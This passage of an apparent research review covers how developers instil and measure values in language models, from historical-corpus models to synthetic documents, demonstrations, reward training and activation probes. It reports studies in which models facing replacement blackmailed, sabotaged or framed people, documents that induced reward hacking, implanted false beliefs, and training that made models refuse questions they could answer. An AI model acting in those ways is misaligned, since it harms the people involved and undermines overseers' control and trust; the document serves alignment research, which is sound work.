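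A base model trained on old newspapers continues text the way they did, so it is likely to produce their prejudices, but it wouldn't necessarily act on them when given a choice. Underwood and colleagues provide good evidence for distinguishing the two. They asked models to write short passages that a particular kind of person might have written at a particular date, and scored how well the content suited that person. Talkie's chat version scored 32.9 out of 100, while GPT-5.6, which was trained on a great deal of text written since 1930, scored 71.7. Writing convincingly from a Victorian point of view therefore can't be enough to show Victorian values, or GPT-5.6 would hold them more firmly than talkie does.

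Talkie did better on another measure. Underwood's team tested whether models gave genuine period passages higher probabilities than false or anachronistic alternatives, and talkie's base version came first among the open models. Talkie is better suited to old text, but its corpus covers many decades and many kinds of writer, and the researchers cite the historian Benjamin Breen for the point that training on nineteenth-century text need not give a model one coherent point of view. A model trained on writers who disagreed about a practice could call it wicked after one prompt and harmless after another, in which case it would have no stable value on the matter.

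The comparison with modern models is also flawed, because GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, style and training as well as in the age of its text. Levine's team trained a closer match, a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation but with text from today's web, and Yakura and colleagues suggest using it in future work. But web pages and printed books also cover different subjects and come from different people, and scanning software introduces many mistakes into old texts. In Levine and colleagues' tests, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on the same texts transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Any of these differences could lead the twins to give different moral verdicts.

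### Text shaped by a censor

A censored corpus is closer to what a developer would produce by withholding contrary data, since a censor removes opinions about a subject but leaves the subject in place. Such a corpus also tends to contain a lot of official praise. A model trained on it might favour the government because the text lacks criticism or because it contains so much praise, and a good experiment would vary the amounts of criticism and praise separately.

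An assistant may refuse to discuss a banned protest because its pretraining text never mentioned it, or because post-training taught it to avoid a subject that the pretraining text did cover. Researchers can't tell which by asking the assistant. They could instead measure whether the base model gives the true account of the protest a higher probability than a false one. They could also fine-tune the assistant briefly on unrelated text, which in O'Brien's experiment disabled an added safeguard but didn't supply the knowledge that the filtered models lacked. If the assistant starts describing the protest after fine-tuning on text that never mentioned it, it had already learned about the protest.

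Kocur's corpus could support a small experiment on censorship. Its records include the place of publication, and the Russian authorities censored the Polish press more heavily than the Austrian authorities did in the later nineteenth century. Researchers could train one model on the text from Russian Poland, which is about 1.3 billion tokens, enough for a model about the size of Kocur's smallest. They could train a second on an equal amount of text from Austrian Poland, matched by decade and type of publication. The two regions differed in other ways, so the results would be suggestive at best.

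### The test nobody reports

The obvious next step is to tell a historical model what happened after its cutoff and ask the moral questions again, but none of these five papers reports such a test. Some participants in Yakura's study came close without meaning to, when they challenged talkie's reasoning or pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups. The researchers measured whether participants changed their views of the past, but did not report whether talkie changed its answers.

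A test could start with the reasons talkie gave for its views. Its objection to mixed marriages rests on a factual claim about how they turn out, so later evidence about real marriages could undermine it. Its reason for supporting the death penalty is that murder is so dreadful that no punishment is too severe, and no statistic contradicts that. If later facts changed the first verdict but not the second, talkie would be treating the evidence as a reasonable person might. If both verdicts changed equally, it would probably be following the most recent text in its prompt. A third group of prompts, with irrelevant passages of the same length, would show how much the answers change regardless of the evidence.

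The model might not understand the new facts. Kocur asked the largest Polish model when the Berlin Wall fell. It answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. Researchers would need to explain later events in words the model knows and check that it understood before asking for a verdict.

Talkie's modern twin can't stand in for a model that was trained on both sides and kept the older view, because the twin may never have had that view. But the 1930 corpus contains some opposing arguments and lacks others, so researchers could challenge the same talkie verdict with an argument that was common before 1931 and with an about equally persuasive one that appeared only later. If the brittleness prediction is right, the later argument should shift the verdict more.

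Further training would be a harder test. Yakura's team propose continuing to train a 1930 model towards 1950 in two versions, one with material about the Second World War and one without. They want people to question both versions, but researchers could also ask them the twelve moral questions. The version without the war would need specially constructed text, since nearly everything written in those years refers to it. Training a third version for equally long on more text from before 1931 would show how much the verdicts change when the model learns nothing new about the world.

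## Training the value in: documents, demonstrations, reasons and reward

Filtering training data can weaken an unwanted expectation in a model, and training on old newspapers can give it the outlook of their time, but neither gives developers much control over which value the model ends up with. Developers who want a particular value write training material for it or have another language model do so. The material can be documents that describe the value, conversations in which an assistant acts on it, or practice scenarios in which good behaviour earns a reward.

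Almost all the models in these experiments were pretrained on unfiltered text, so the results show how well developers can train a value in, but not what withholding contrary data adds.

### A recipe for synthetic documents

Synthetic document training continues pretraining on machine-written text that treats a claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false facts, for instance that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their findings concern factual beliefs, but researchers use much the same method for values. For the ship dispatcher, the steps would be:

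1. **Write a specification.** Slocum's team wrote several paragraphs about a world in which the false fact was true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. The dispatcher's specification would contain the charter, the case for it and the way it settles hard cases.
2. **Vary the documents.** A language model lists types of document, such as news reports, textbook chapters and company memos, and then thinks of several ideas for each type.
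3. **Generate them.** Slocum's documents were about 500 tokens long.
4. **Criticise and revise.** A model checks each draft and rewrites it. One round of this strengthened the implanted belief, but a second round didn't help and sometimes did slight harm.
5. **Mix with ordinary text.** Slocum's team added one web page for every synthetic document and put a short tag in front of each synthetic one. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions.
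6. **Train.** The model learns to predict the next token of the mixture. Slocum's team used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages to train Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights that had already been through post-training.

Generating 40,000 documents cost about $80 with a small Anthropic model, so money is not much of an obstacle.

Slocum and colleagues tested what makes the documents work by having Claude improve a poor set of drafts one feature at a time. Removing contradictions with the specification and stating the fact more directly both helped a lot. Making the documents look realistic helped much less, and whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. These results fit O'Brien's suspicion that the false biology documents failed because they had no shared story.

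The team kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they came from. Models trained on less varied documents did about as well when asked directly about the false fact, but were worse at applying it to related problems, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. If the same is true of values, a dispatcher trained on 40,000 near-copies of one article might describe the charter perfectly but still send the cheapest crew.

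The false beliefs usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. Other researchers use similar amounts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), for example, describes models trained once through 10,000 documents per fact. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set worked nearly as well as writing new documents. For one implausible claim, belief was 80% with 40,000 different documents but 50% with 2,000 repeated ones.

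A document can also change behaviour without containing an example of it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The documents never showed Claude doing this, but the models exploited such flaws more often or less often depending on what the documents said about Claude. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

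The realism of the documents made little difference in Slocum's experiments, so the models apparently did not discount them for being artificial. A more capable model might, particularly if someone asked it to consider where its opinions came from.

### Documents or conversations

Training on documents and training on conversations minimise the same kind of loss:

loss = −Σ mₜ log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

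Here xₜ is the token at position t, π is the probability the model gives to that token after reading the earlier ones, and mₜ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 otherwise. In a synthetic document, every token counts except the tag. In a conversation, developers usually count only the assistant's reply, so the model reads the user's message but doesn't learn to produce it.

At least part of the advantage of documents comes from training the model on all of their text, whereas in conversations it is often trained only on the replies. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their documents with conversations, the model learned the false facts less well if it was trained only on the replies, but as well as from documents if it was trained on both sides of the conversation.

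The amount of text that counts in training probably doesn't fully explain why documents work better than conversations. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to teach a model the contents of Anthropic's constitution. They turned each of their documents into a conversation by adding a user's question and using a lightly reworded version of the document as the reply, so nearly all the text still counted in training. Models trained on the documents nevertheless recalled the constitution better and invented fewer claims about it than models trained on the conversations. On open-ended questions about values, the document-trained models did only slightly better.

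Kutasov's team say they don't fully understand why documents work better, but they hypothesize that a model gets most of its information from documents during pretraining and learns from conversations mainly how to use it. If a training conversation has the assistant state an unfamiliar fact about itself, the model might learn the fact, or it might learn that assistants make up facts about themselves.

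### Adding good examples instead of removing bad ones

Tice and colleagues used synthetic documents to train values, on a far larger scale. For each of the 2,671 test questions based on articles and podcasts, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose the good action. The documents included research papers, news reports, science fiction and film summaries. The researchers added 5 billion tokens of these documents to pretraining and half a billion to midtraining, about 1% of the text at each stage. They did not filter the rest of the corpus.

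Misaligned choices on these questions fell from 45% to 9%, but the documents described the same situations as the questions. The questions based on a textbook are a fairer test because nobody wrote documents to match them, and on those the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering alone reduced the two rates only to 31% and 22%, respectively.

Position bias can't explain such low scores, because it pushes them towards 50%. If a model scores 9%, position bias can have decided at most 18% of its answers. However, the textbook questions offered two options and concerned the same general risks as the documents. The result therefore shows that the preference carried over to new situations of a familiar kind, but not that the model would act well in a long task with real tools.

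The comparison with filtering is also complicated because the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in difficult situations, whereas the added documents often showed an AI considering the bad action and explained why it chose the good one. Tice and colleagues think this helped. If so, their most successful method depended on including the bad action in the training text, which is close to the opposite of withholding it.

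The documents also worked when the researchers added them late. One model trained on half a billion tokens of the documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining text, at the end of base training. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action in 15.2% of cases. A model that had trained on eleven times as many document tokens, spread throughout base training, did so in 13.2%. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were added throughout, and to 47% when they were added at the end. Some of these differences may be chance, because there was only one run of each model.

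### Giving the reasons for an example

A demonstration is usually consistent with several reasons for the behavior it shows. In Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, the documents a model was trained on beforehand determined which reason it learned. The researchers also trained some copies of the model on the documents and then on general instruction data, without the cheese examples. These copies showed the intended value less strongly in new areas, so the examples helped the value generalize beyond what the documents achieved alone.

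Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model in charge of a company's email finds out that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Their specification explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify bad means, and how Buddhist ideas about impermanence might help an AI accept its own ending. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on documents about this specification and then on short conversations in which an assistant followed it.

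The main baseline used no documents. It was modelled on the first stage of a method called deliberative alignment, and used the same sort of conversations with written reasoning added before each reply.

| Model | Misaligned at the start | After conversations with reasoning | After documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. This is good evidence that the model learns different things from each, especially since the conversations contained no tools or threats of replacement.

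The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed. When Li's team varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, Qwen2.5 with documents needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same performance. That comparison excludes the documents themselves, which totaled 41 million tokens. With the largest fine-tuning sets, Qwen3 trained on conversations with reasoning but no documents caught up with the version that had both, and both had misalignment rates near zero. The documents may therefore matter less to a developer with plenty of good demonstrations, although a harder test might still show a difference between the two versions.

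Li's team also compared reasons with rules. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first had only those rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third instead added many detailed rules, to match the second in length. Both additions reduced misalignment, but reasons were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5, this happened 20% of the time with the core rules alone, 12% with more rules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

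A possible drawback of giving reasons is that people can dispute them. In Li's specification, one reason against using harmful means is that a model's knowledge is limited, so a user might try to persuade the model that it knows enough in this case. A bare rule gives the user no reason to dispute, though the experiment suggests that a model can get around a bare rule without any help.

### Why good answers were not enough for Claude

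Anthropic's own training sets provide more evidence about reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them in three fictional situations where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before this training, the model did so 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first generated similar dilemmas and trained the model on replies in which the assistant behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these examples, or 30 million tokens, reduced the rate only to 15%. They then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the replies, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and deleted those instructions before training. The new replies reached the same decisions but discussed the ethics more, and training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

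| Training set | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set looks very little like the test. In its conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant, which has no tools and nothing to gain, helps them think it through. Training on this set still worked as well as training on a set 28 times larger, made of dilemmas that closely resembled the test.

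The dataset is small, but a lot of work went into each conversation. The researchers divided the constitution into sections, generated situations that each section applied to, and had Claude draft and improve the user's message. Claude then wrote a reply and rewrote it while referring to the relevant section. Most of the benefit came from rewriting the reply. Without that step, misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. When the researchers skipped rewriting the user's message, it was 2%, which is within the margin of error.

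Training on dilemmas that resemble the test has another weakness, which is that a better score may say little about behaviour elsewhere. The versions of Sonnet 4 trained this way didn't improve on a broader automated audit, whereas the one trained on advice did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after training it partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. (The two models differ in other ways too.)

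The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories describe a character's thoughts as it sets boundaries, copes with criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Many involve undramatic situations, such as an awkward exchange with a user. Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 19% covers only blackmail, so it isn't comparable with the 22% average above. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 relative to the documents alone.

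A model could memorise a constitution without following it. Kutasov's team found that models that recalled the document better also tended to behave better, which is mildly reassuring. But the models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and the difference remained even in Opus 4.5. Some of the training apparently taught the models facts about a character called Claude that they did not fully apply to themselves.

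Anthropic designed the training, chose the tests and ran them on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. The Qwen experiments show that the general approach works on another company's models, but two of Kutasov's co-authors also worked on those experiments, so a replication by an independent group would still be valuable.

### Reactions that imply a belief

A model can learn a belief that is never stated in its training data. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each training set contained about 343 reactions, all written from the point of view of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves, such as being incapable or being lovable. The study covered beliefs rather than values,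 but developers use very similar data to give an assistant a personality.

The researchers then gave the models new situations and asked them to choose among six replies, one for each belief. They looked at kinds of question the training had not covered, such as how the model would cope with a problem or explain an event. Before training, the models chose the relevant reply 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose it between 31% and 41% of the time.

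The effect extended to tasks unrelated to feelings. Models trained to react as an incapable person would were more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions. When they couldn't choose that answer, they got about as many questions right as models trained on the opposite belief. On questions that both groups could answer, they chose "I don't know" between 2.7 and 5.6 times as often. A developer who wanted a modest assistant could easily end up with one that declines to answer questions it could get right.

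Control models trained on emotionally neutral replies also chose "worthy" more often after training, by 14 to 24 percentage points, although those replies expressed no such belief. Models trained on "worthy" reactions chose it 5 to 17 points more often than the controls.

In one model, Wu's team replaced some of the training replies with either neutral replies or replies that expressed a different belief. The replies expressing a different belief weakened the intended belief about six points more, on average, than the neutral ones did. Training therefore seems to install a belief more effectively when contrary replies are withheld. This result does not show how long the belief lasts, and the team did not test responses to contrary evidence. The effect of the training shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size when they removed the instruction telling the model to act as an ordinary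 person talking to a counsellor, or replaced it with a standard assistant's instruction.

Opinions may spread in a similar way. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, but it still affected a separate test of gender bias.

### Rewarding good behaviour

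Unlike the methods so far, which train the model to imitate text that someone else wrote, reinforcement learning trains it on its own replies. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used this method to strengthen traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure, for instance by encouraging the model to overstate a scientific conclusion, and mixed a small amount of this data into an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. Their baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computation, but without the added data.

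The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of behaviour such as deception, harmful advice and cheating on tasks. Many of these tests measure related behaviour, so the 44 wins are weaker evidence than 44 independent results would be, and the count doesn't show how large the improvements were. The tests of whether the training carried over to other subjects are more informative. A model trained on the traits only in conversations about health also became less deceptive in other areas. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, still gave better answers to health questions that doctors had helped to grade.

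Jagadeesh and colleagues got a broad effect without using synthetic documents first, so the documents aren't essential. But their starting model was OpenAI's own and had presumably already learned a good deal about decent behaviour. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces. If a dispatcher never sends the fair crew, it never earns the reward for doing so, so the developer has to supply examples first.

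The scoring procedure is the other weak point. If it rewards replies that merely sound honest, the model will learn to sound honest. Similarly, Kutasov's team say of their own work that they wouldn't expect good documents and conversations to stop a model from learning to cheat if later rewards encourage cheating.

Variety helps when training with reward, as it does when training on documents. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more elaborate instructions to their ordinary safety conversations. The tools weren't useful for the tasks and the users' requests stayed the same, but the model improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. They think training on more varied settings makes a model less likely to treat good behaviour as belonging only in simple chats.

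### Which stage sets the values

Bhatia and colleagues measured values by asking models 550 questions on eleven contested topics and having GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They repeated the test throughout post-training to see when the answers changed. The test doesn't measure what a model chooses to do.

Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, even on data that nobody had designed to teach values. Within the first 9% of training on real conversations between people and ChatGPT, one small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers about immigration. The same model trained instead on machine-written tasks became 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more neutral.

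The formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference optimisation, shows why standard datasets changed the answers less. DPO minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

where y₁ is the preferred reply to the prompt x, y₂ is the rejected one, π₀ is the model before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. If both replies take the same side on immigration and differ only in style, the model can reduce the loss by changing its style alone.

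To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. When the preferred replies supported immigration, as the model already tended to, DPO raised its support by 53 points. When the preferred replies opposed immigration, the model shifted only partway towards opposition. Slocum's team similarly found that false claims were easier to implant when a model already assigned them a fairly high probability. Developers should probably expect more trouble training in a value that goes against what the model has already learned.

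Another method, PPO, left the answers almost unchanged even with the opposing pairs. PPO penalizes departures from the earlier model, and the answers changed more when the researchers reduced that penalty.

The conclusion that ordinary preference data changes little also needs qualifying. On climate change, one of the three methods the team tested raised support by 27 points using a standard dataset, and PPO raised it by 20.

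The released versions of Olmo 3 suggest a larger role for preference optimisation. After each stage of training, researchers gave the 7-billion-weight chat model 43,960 requests that each set two values against each other, then ranked 265 values by how strongly its replies favoured them. The ranking changed most during instruction fine-tuning and the preference optimisation that followed. It changed less during an earlier round of fine-tuning on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Instruction fine-tuning made the model more cautious, and preference optimisation then reversed some of that.

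Part of this may be a change in how often the model refused requests, not in what it valued. For some values, the highest-scoring reply was consistently a refusal, so a model that refused more would appear to hold all of those values more strongly. The researchers wrote a second test without refusals, and the same values still tended to move together, though less so.

The Olmo and Bhatia studies used different data and different tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both found large changes during supervised fine-tuning. Neither varied the documents the model was trained on before that stage, which caused the different results in Li's cheese experiment. No single stage sets a model's values, so a developer who controls only one stage can't be sure of the result.

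The methods also differ in how much material they need and in how they tend to fail:

| Method | Data in these experiments | What the model mainly learns | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 20 million tokens for one false fact; 5.5 billion for AI behaviour when added throughout training | Content, reasons and expectations about how an AI behaves | The model can describe the value without applying it to itself |
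| Demonstrations alone | About 30 million tokens | Good actions in situations like the training examples | Behaviour improves little in unfamiliar situations |
| Demonstrations with reasons | 3 million tokens of carefully rewritten advice | Principles that carry over to new situations | Most of the benefit disappears if the replies are mediocre |
| First-person reactions | About 343 short replies per belief | An outlook that the replies imply but don't state | Unplanned side effects, and a weaker effect in other roles |
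| Preference pairs | 9,453 prompts with opposing replies | A stronger form of a stance the model already leans towards | Little change if both replies express the same value, or if the value is new to the model |
| Reinforcement learning on chosen traits | A small share of a standard training run | Behaviour that earns reward across many tasks | The model learns to satisfy the scoring procedure instead of the value |

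## Measuring whether the value is held

Training can produce a model that endorses a value in words but doesn't follow it when making choices, so developers need tests that detect this gap. In the weakest tests, they ask the model what it remembers or thinks. In stronger ones, they make it choose between the value and something else, increase what it must give up to follow the value, or place the choice inside a longer task. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, which is hard to fake but also hard to interpret.

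### Asking the model

The easiest test is whether the model remembers the value's wording. Baines and colleagues wrote a multiple-choice quiz on their shipping charter, with 14 questions for each of its seven clauses. They also asked the dispatcher models to explain how they would pick a crew. Good answers show that a model absorbed the training documents, but not that it follows the charter. Nor would bad answers show that a model's choices violate the charter, since a control model that had never read it still picked the crew it favors in 98% of conflicts after fine-tuning on examples of the right choice.

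Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask the model what it prefers, including in new situations. One of the team's questions asks whether an order should go to the supplier who is owed it under a fairness policy or to a cheaper one. But the model's answer has no consequences, and such questions failed to identify the dispatcher that endorsed the charter but mostly chose profit. Baines and colleagues compare this dispatcher with a model that Anthropic researchers trained to seek reward, which took destructive actions to get reward but looked normal in chat tests.

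The results also depend on which answers are allowed. In *Mind the Gap*, letting models answer "equal" or "depends" to abstract questions removed their weakest preferences, and the remaining ranking matched their forced choices in concrete scenarios much better. When the scenarios also allowed these answers, many models chose them consistently, and the match fell to around zero or below. A sensible design would therefore allow neutral answers to the abstract questions and force a choice in the scenarios.

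### Making the dispatcher choose

The dispatcher's charter ranks crews without regard to price. A crew qualifies for a route if its skill at least equals the route's difficulty, it has made fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the route requires. The route goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew with the longest wait since its last run, then the most deferrals that quarter, and finally the lowest registry rank.

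In one training example, five crews bid for a route of difficulty 4 that needs three sailors for five days. Kest has skill 5 and the others have at most 3, so Kest is the right choice under the charter. Kest charges 40 coins up front, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for the specialty, for a total of 405. The next cheapest crew, Uvara, would cost 510. Kest is also the most profitable choice, so the example is ambiguous.

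Suppose Uvara's up-front charge were 35 coins instead of 235. Uvara would then cost 310 coins in total and be the more profitable choice, but Kest would still be the choice under the charter. Researchers can therefore turn agreement into conflict by changing only the prices, which are irrelevant under the charter. In their main experiment, Baines and colleagues tested each model on 3,000 such conflicts, using ten layouts that the model hadn't seen. The training cases had used 90 other layouts, including memos, tables and telegrams.

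They sorted the replies into four groups: the charter's crew, the cheapest crew, some other crew, and replies their software couldn't read. One profit-trained model picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 62% after fine-tuning that included a few examples favouring profit. The other 38% of its replies were unreadable, so the model had not switched to the charter.

A forced choice shows which motive wins in cases of this kind, but not what that motive is. The charter is a fixed procedure, so a model could follow it out of obedience without caring about fairness. Some of the training documents encourage this. One warns clerks against considering a crew's informal rest preferences, which a dispatcher that cared about fairness might want to know. To test whether a model cares about fairness, researchers would need to give it decisions that the charter doesn't cover, such as how to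 divide a bonus among the crews.

### Why the researchers invented a world

The charter and its terminology are fictional, so any knowledge a model has of the clauses must come from the researchers' own documents, and the researchers can measure how much of that text each model received. A model's answers about a real shipping company could come from anything in its pretraining text, which contains many opinions about fairness, profit and such companies.

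An invented charter also suits a study of withheld data, because nobody has published a case against it and the documents used to teach it never deliberately named the profit rule in order to reject it. However, the pretraining text still contained the ordinary arguments for profit, so the researchers had withheld objections to the charter but not every reason to choose the cheapest crew.

A model brings some attitude to fairness and profit even when the ports are imaginary, because both are real ideas. Baines and colleagues therefore set the price ranges so that the control model would split its choices roughly evenly. In the main experiment, that model picked the charter's crew 37% of the time and the cheapest 55%. The first version of the test had a worse problem because the charter didn't always single out one crew. Models then chose the cheapest of those left, which mixed the two motives.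 The team found this only by testing the trained models, and now recommends writing simple checks in advance.

### Raising the price

Two dispatchers could choose the fair crew equally often at ordinary prices and still differ in how much they would pay for fairness. To measure this difference, researchers can set the fair crew's price at a multiple of the cheapest price and raise that multiple step by step. This gives a curve showing how often each dispatcher chooses the fair crew at each price, instead of a single score. Baines and colleagues found that charter-trained models with only ambiguous fine-tuning kept choosing the fair crew as its price rose.

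A flat curve can mean that the model is willing to pay, or that it is overlooking the prices. When the prices were too close together, models didn't reliably respond to the difference, so the researchers widened the range. Asking the model to calculate each crew's total cost would also help. If it gets the totals right and still picks the expensive crew, it is less likely to have overlooked the prices.

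### Giving the model a task

In a task with tools, the model has to apply the value while doing something else. A model acting as a dispatcher might spend a day booking crews through company software, with a budget report due in the evening, without any prompt indicating that fairness is at stake. Such tasks are closer to how people use models and much harder to pass by repeating phrases from the training documents.

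Scoring is also harder, because a good outcome can happen for the wrong reason. Baines and colleagues also invented a programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons. After training, models solved more problems, including some whose reference solutions used rules the models had never practised. The models had found workarounds that avoided those rules, though the researchers at first thought they were applying them. Similarly, a month of evenly shared voyages doesn't prove that the dispatcher was trying to be fair. The dispatcher may have chosen those crews because they were cheap, so the test has to examine the individual bookings.

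### How deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues developed the most systematic set of tests, though for facts rather than values. Their measure, belief depth, is how far an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in ordinary pretraining. It has three parts, and each suggests a test for the dispatcher:

| Part of belief depth | How the researchers tested a false fact | A possible test for the dispatcher's value |
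|---|---|---|
| Generality | Have the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about the fact's consequences, or make estimates that depend on it | Have it run a booking system or divide a bonus |
| Robustness | Tell the model it was trained on something false, ask it to criticise a text that states the fact, or have another model argue with it for four turns | Argue for profit, or ask it to criticise the charter |
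| Internal representation | Check whether the model represents the false statement as it represents true ones | Look for internal activity that predicts and controls its choice of crew |

The researchers implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility, from recent events that never happened to a new law of gravity. Models trained on synthetic documents about these facts generally used them in related tasks and, when challenged, mostly held to all but the least plausible. Models given a false fact in a persuasive system prompt also used it in related tasks, but they often abandoned it when challenged. Testing only whether models used the facts in related tasks would have made the two methods look much more alike than they were.

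Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but when researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as the error.

To score the tests, a second model judged whether each answer fitted the true fact or the false one, and the team discarded answers that didn't clearly fit either. A model that hedged on 80 questions out of 100 and gave the implanted answer to the other 20 would therefore score 100%. Anyone adapting these tests to values should report how many answers they discarded, because hedging may be the first sign that a value is weakening.

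### Looking inside with a probe

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read some property of the text from those numbers. To detect whether a model treats a statement as true, researchers record its activations h on many statements they know to be true or false, then fit weights w and a constant b so that

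P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. (As in the DPO formula, σ keeps the result between 0 and 1.) The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a new statement lies along it.

Slocum and colleagues fitted probes to one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied the probes to the implanted facts. A fact passed if the probe classified the false statement as true and the original true statement as false. Pass rates were high for both synthetic documents and system prompts, except on the most implausible facts. But the prompted models were the ones that gave up their claims under pressure, so passing this test can't by itself show that a belief is deep.

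The team also ran a stricter test on a smaller Llama model with 20 false facts and 20 true facts implanted together. This time they trained the probes to separate true from false on 59 topics, including implanted facts, and tested them on the one topic left out. The probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods but classified the most plausible ones as true. These were all of the falsehoods about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

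Even when a probe can tell an implanted fact from a genuine one, the model may still believe both. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement looked.

A truth probe doesn't transfer directly to values, because there is no agreed list of true and false values to train it on. Researchers can instead use a probe to predict what the model is about to do. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, did this with Llama 3.3, which answered some mildly objectionable requests and asked a clarifying question in response to others. The probe used the model's activations just before it began its reply to predict which it would do, with 87% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing.

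There were only 100 examples and 8,192 numbers in each set of activations, so a probe could have fitted the data perfectly by chance. Jalal-Kamali therefore scored it only on examples it hadn't trained on, and repeated the procedure 200 times with shuffled labels to see how well it did on noise. Jalal-Kamali also tested a probe on the activations of a tiny model that had not written any of the replies. That probe still reached 72% because some requests were more ambiguous than others, so much of what the first probe detected may have been in the prompts.

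A model may contain information it doesn't use, so Jalal-Kamali tested whether changing the activations changed the model's behavior. When they were pushed along a direction calculated from the same examples, the model asked clarifying questions in 0% to 86% of test cases, depending on which way and how strongly they were pushed. Removing that direction cut the rate from 42% to 18% on one half of the examples and from 46% to 10% on the other. Removing a random direction made almost no difference.

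A similar experiment on the dispatcher would be better evidence than a probe alone. If removing one direction made the dispatcher choose the cheapest crew but left its arithmetic and its knowledge of the charter intact, that direction would probably be part of what makes it follow the charter. The experiment still wouldn't show whether the dispatcher cares about fairness or about obeying the charter.

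### Calculating persistence

Researchers can repeat all of these tests after a challenge and use the results to calculate persistence, (T₁ − C₁) / (T₀ − C₀). In this invented example, each rate is how often a model picks the fair crew.

| | Before the challenge | After the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model (T) | 90% | 60% |
| Control model (C) | 30% | 35% |
| Difference | 60 points | 25 points |

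Persistence is 25/60, or about 42%. Dividing the trained model's scores alone, 60/90, would overstate it at 67%, because the control, which was never given the value, now picks the fair crew 35% of the time. Something in the challenge raised the control's score, perhaps because an argument against fairness has to mention fairness, which could influence any model a little.

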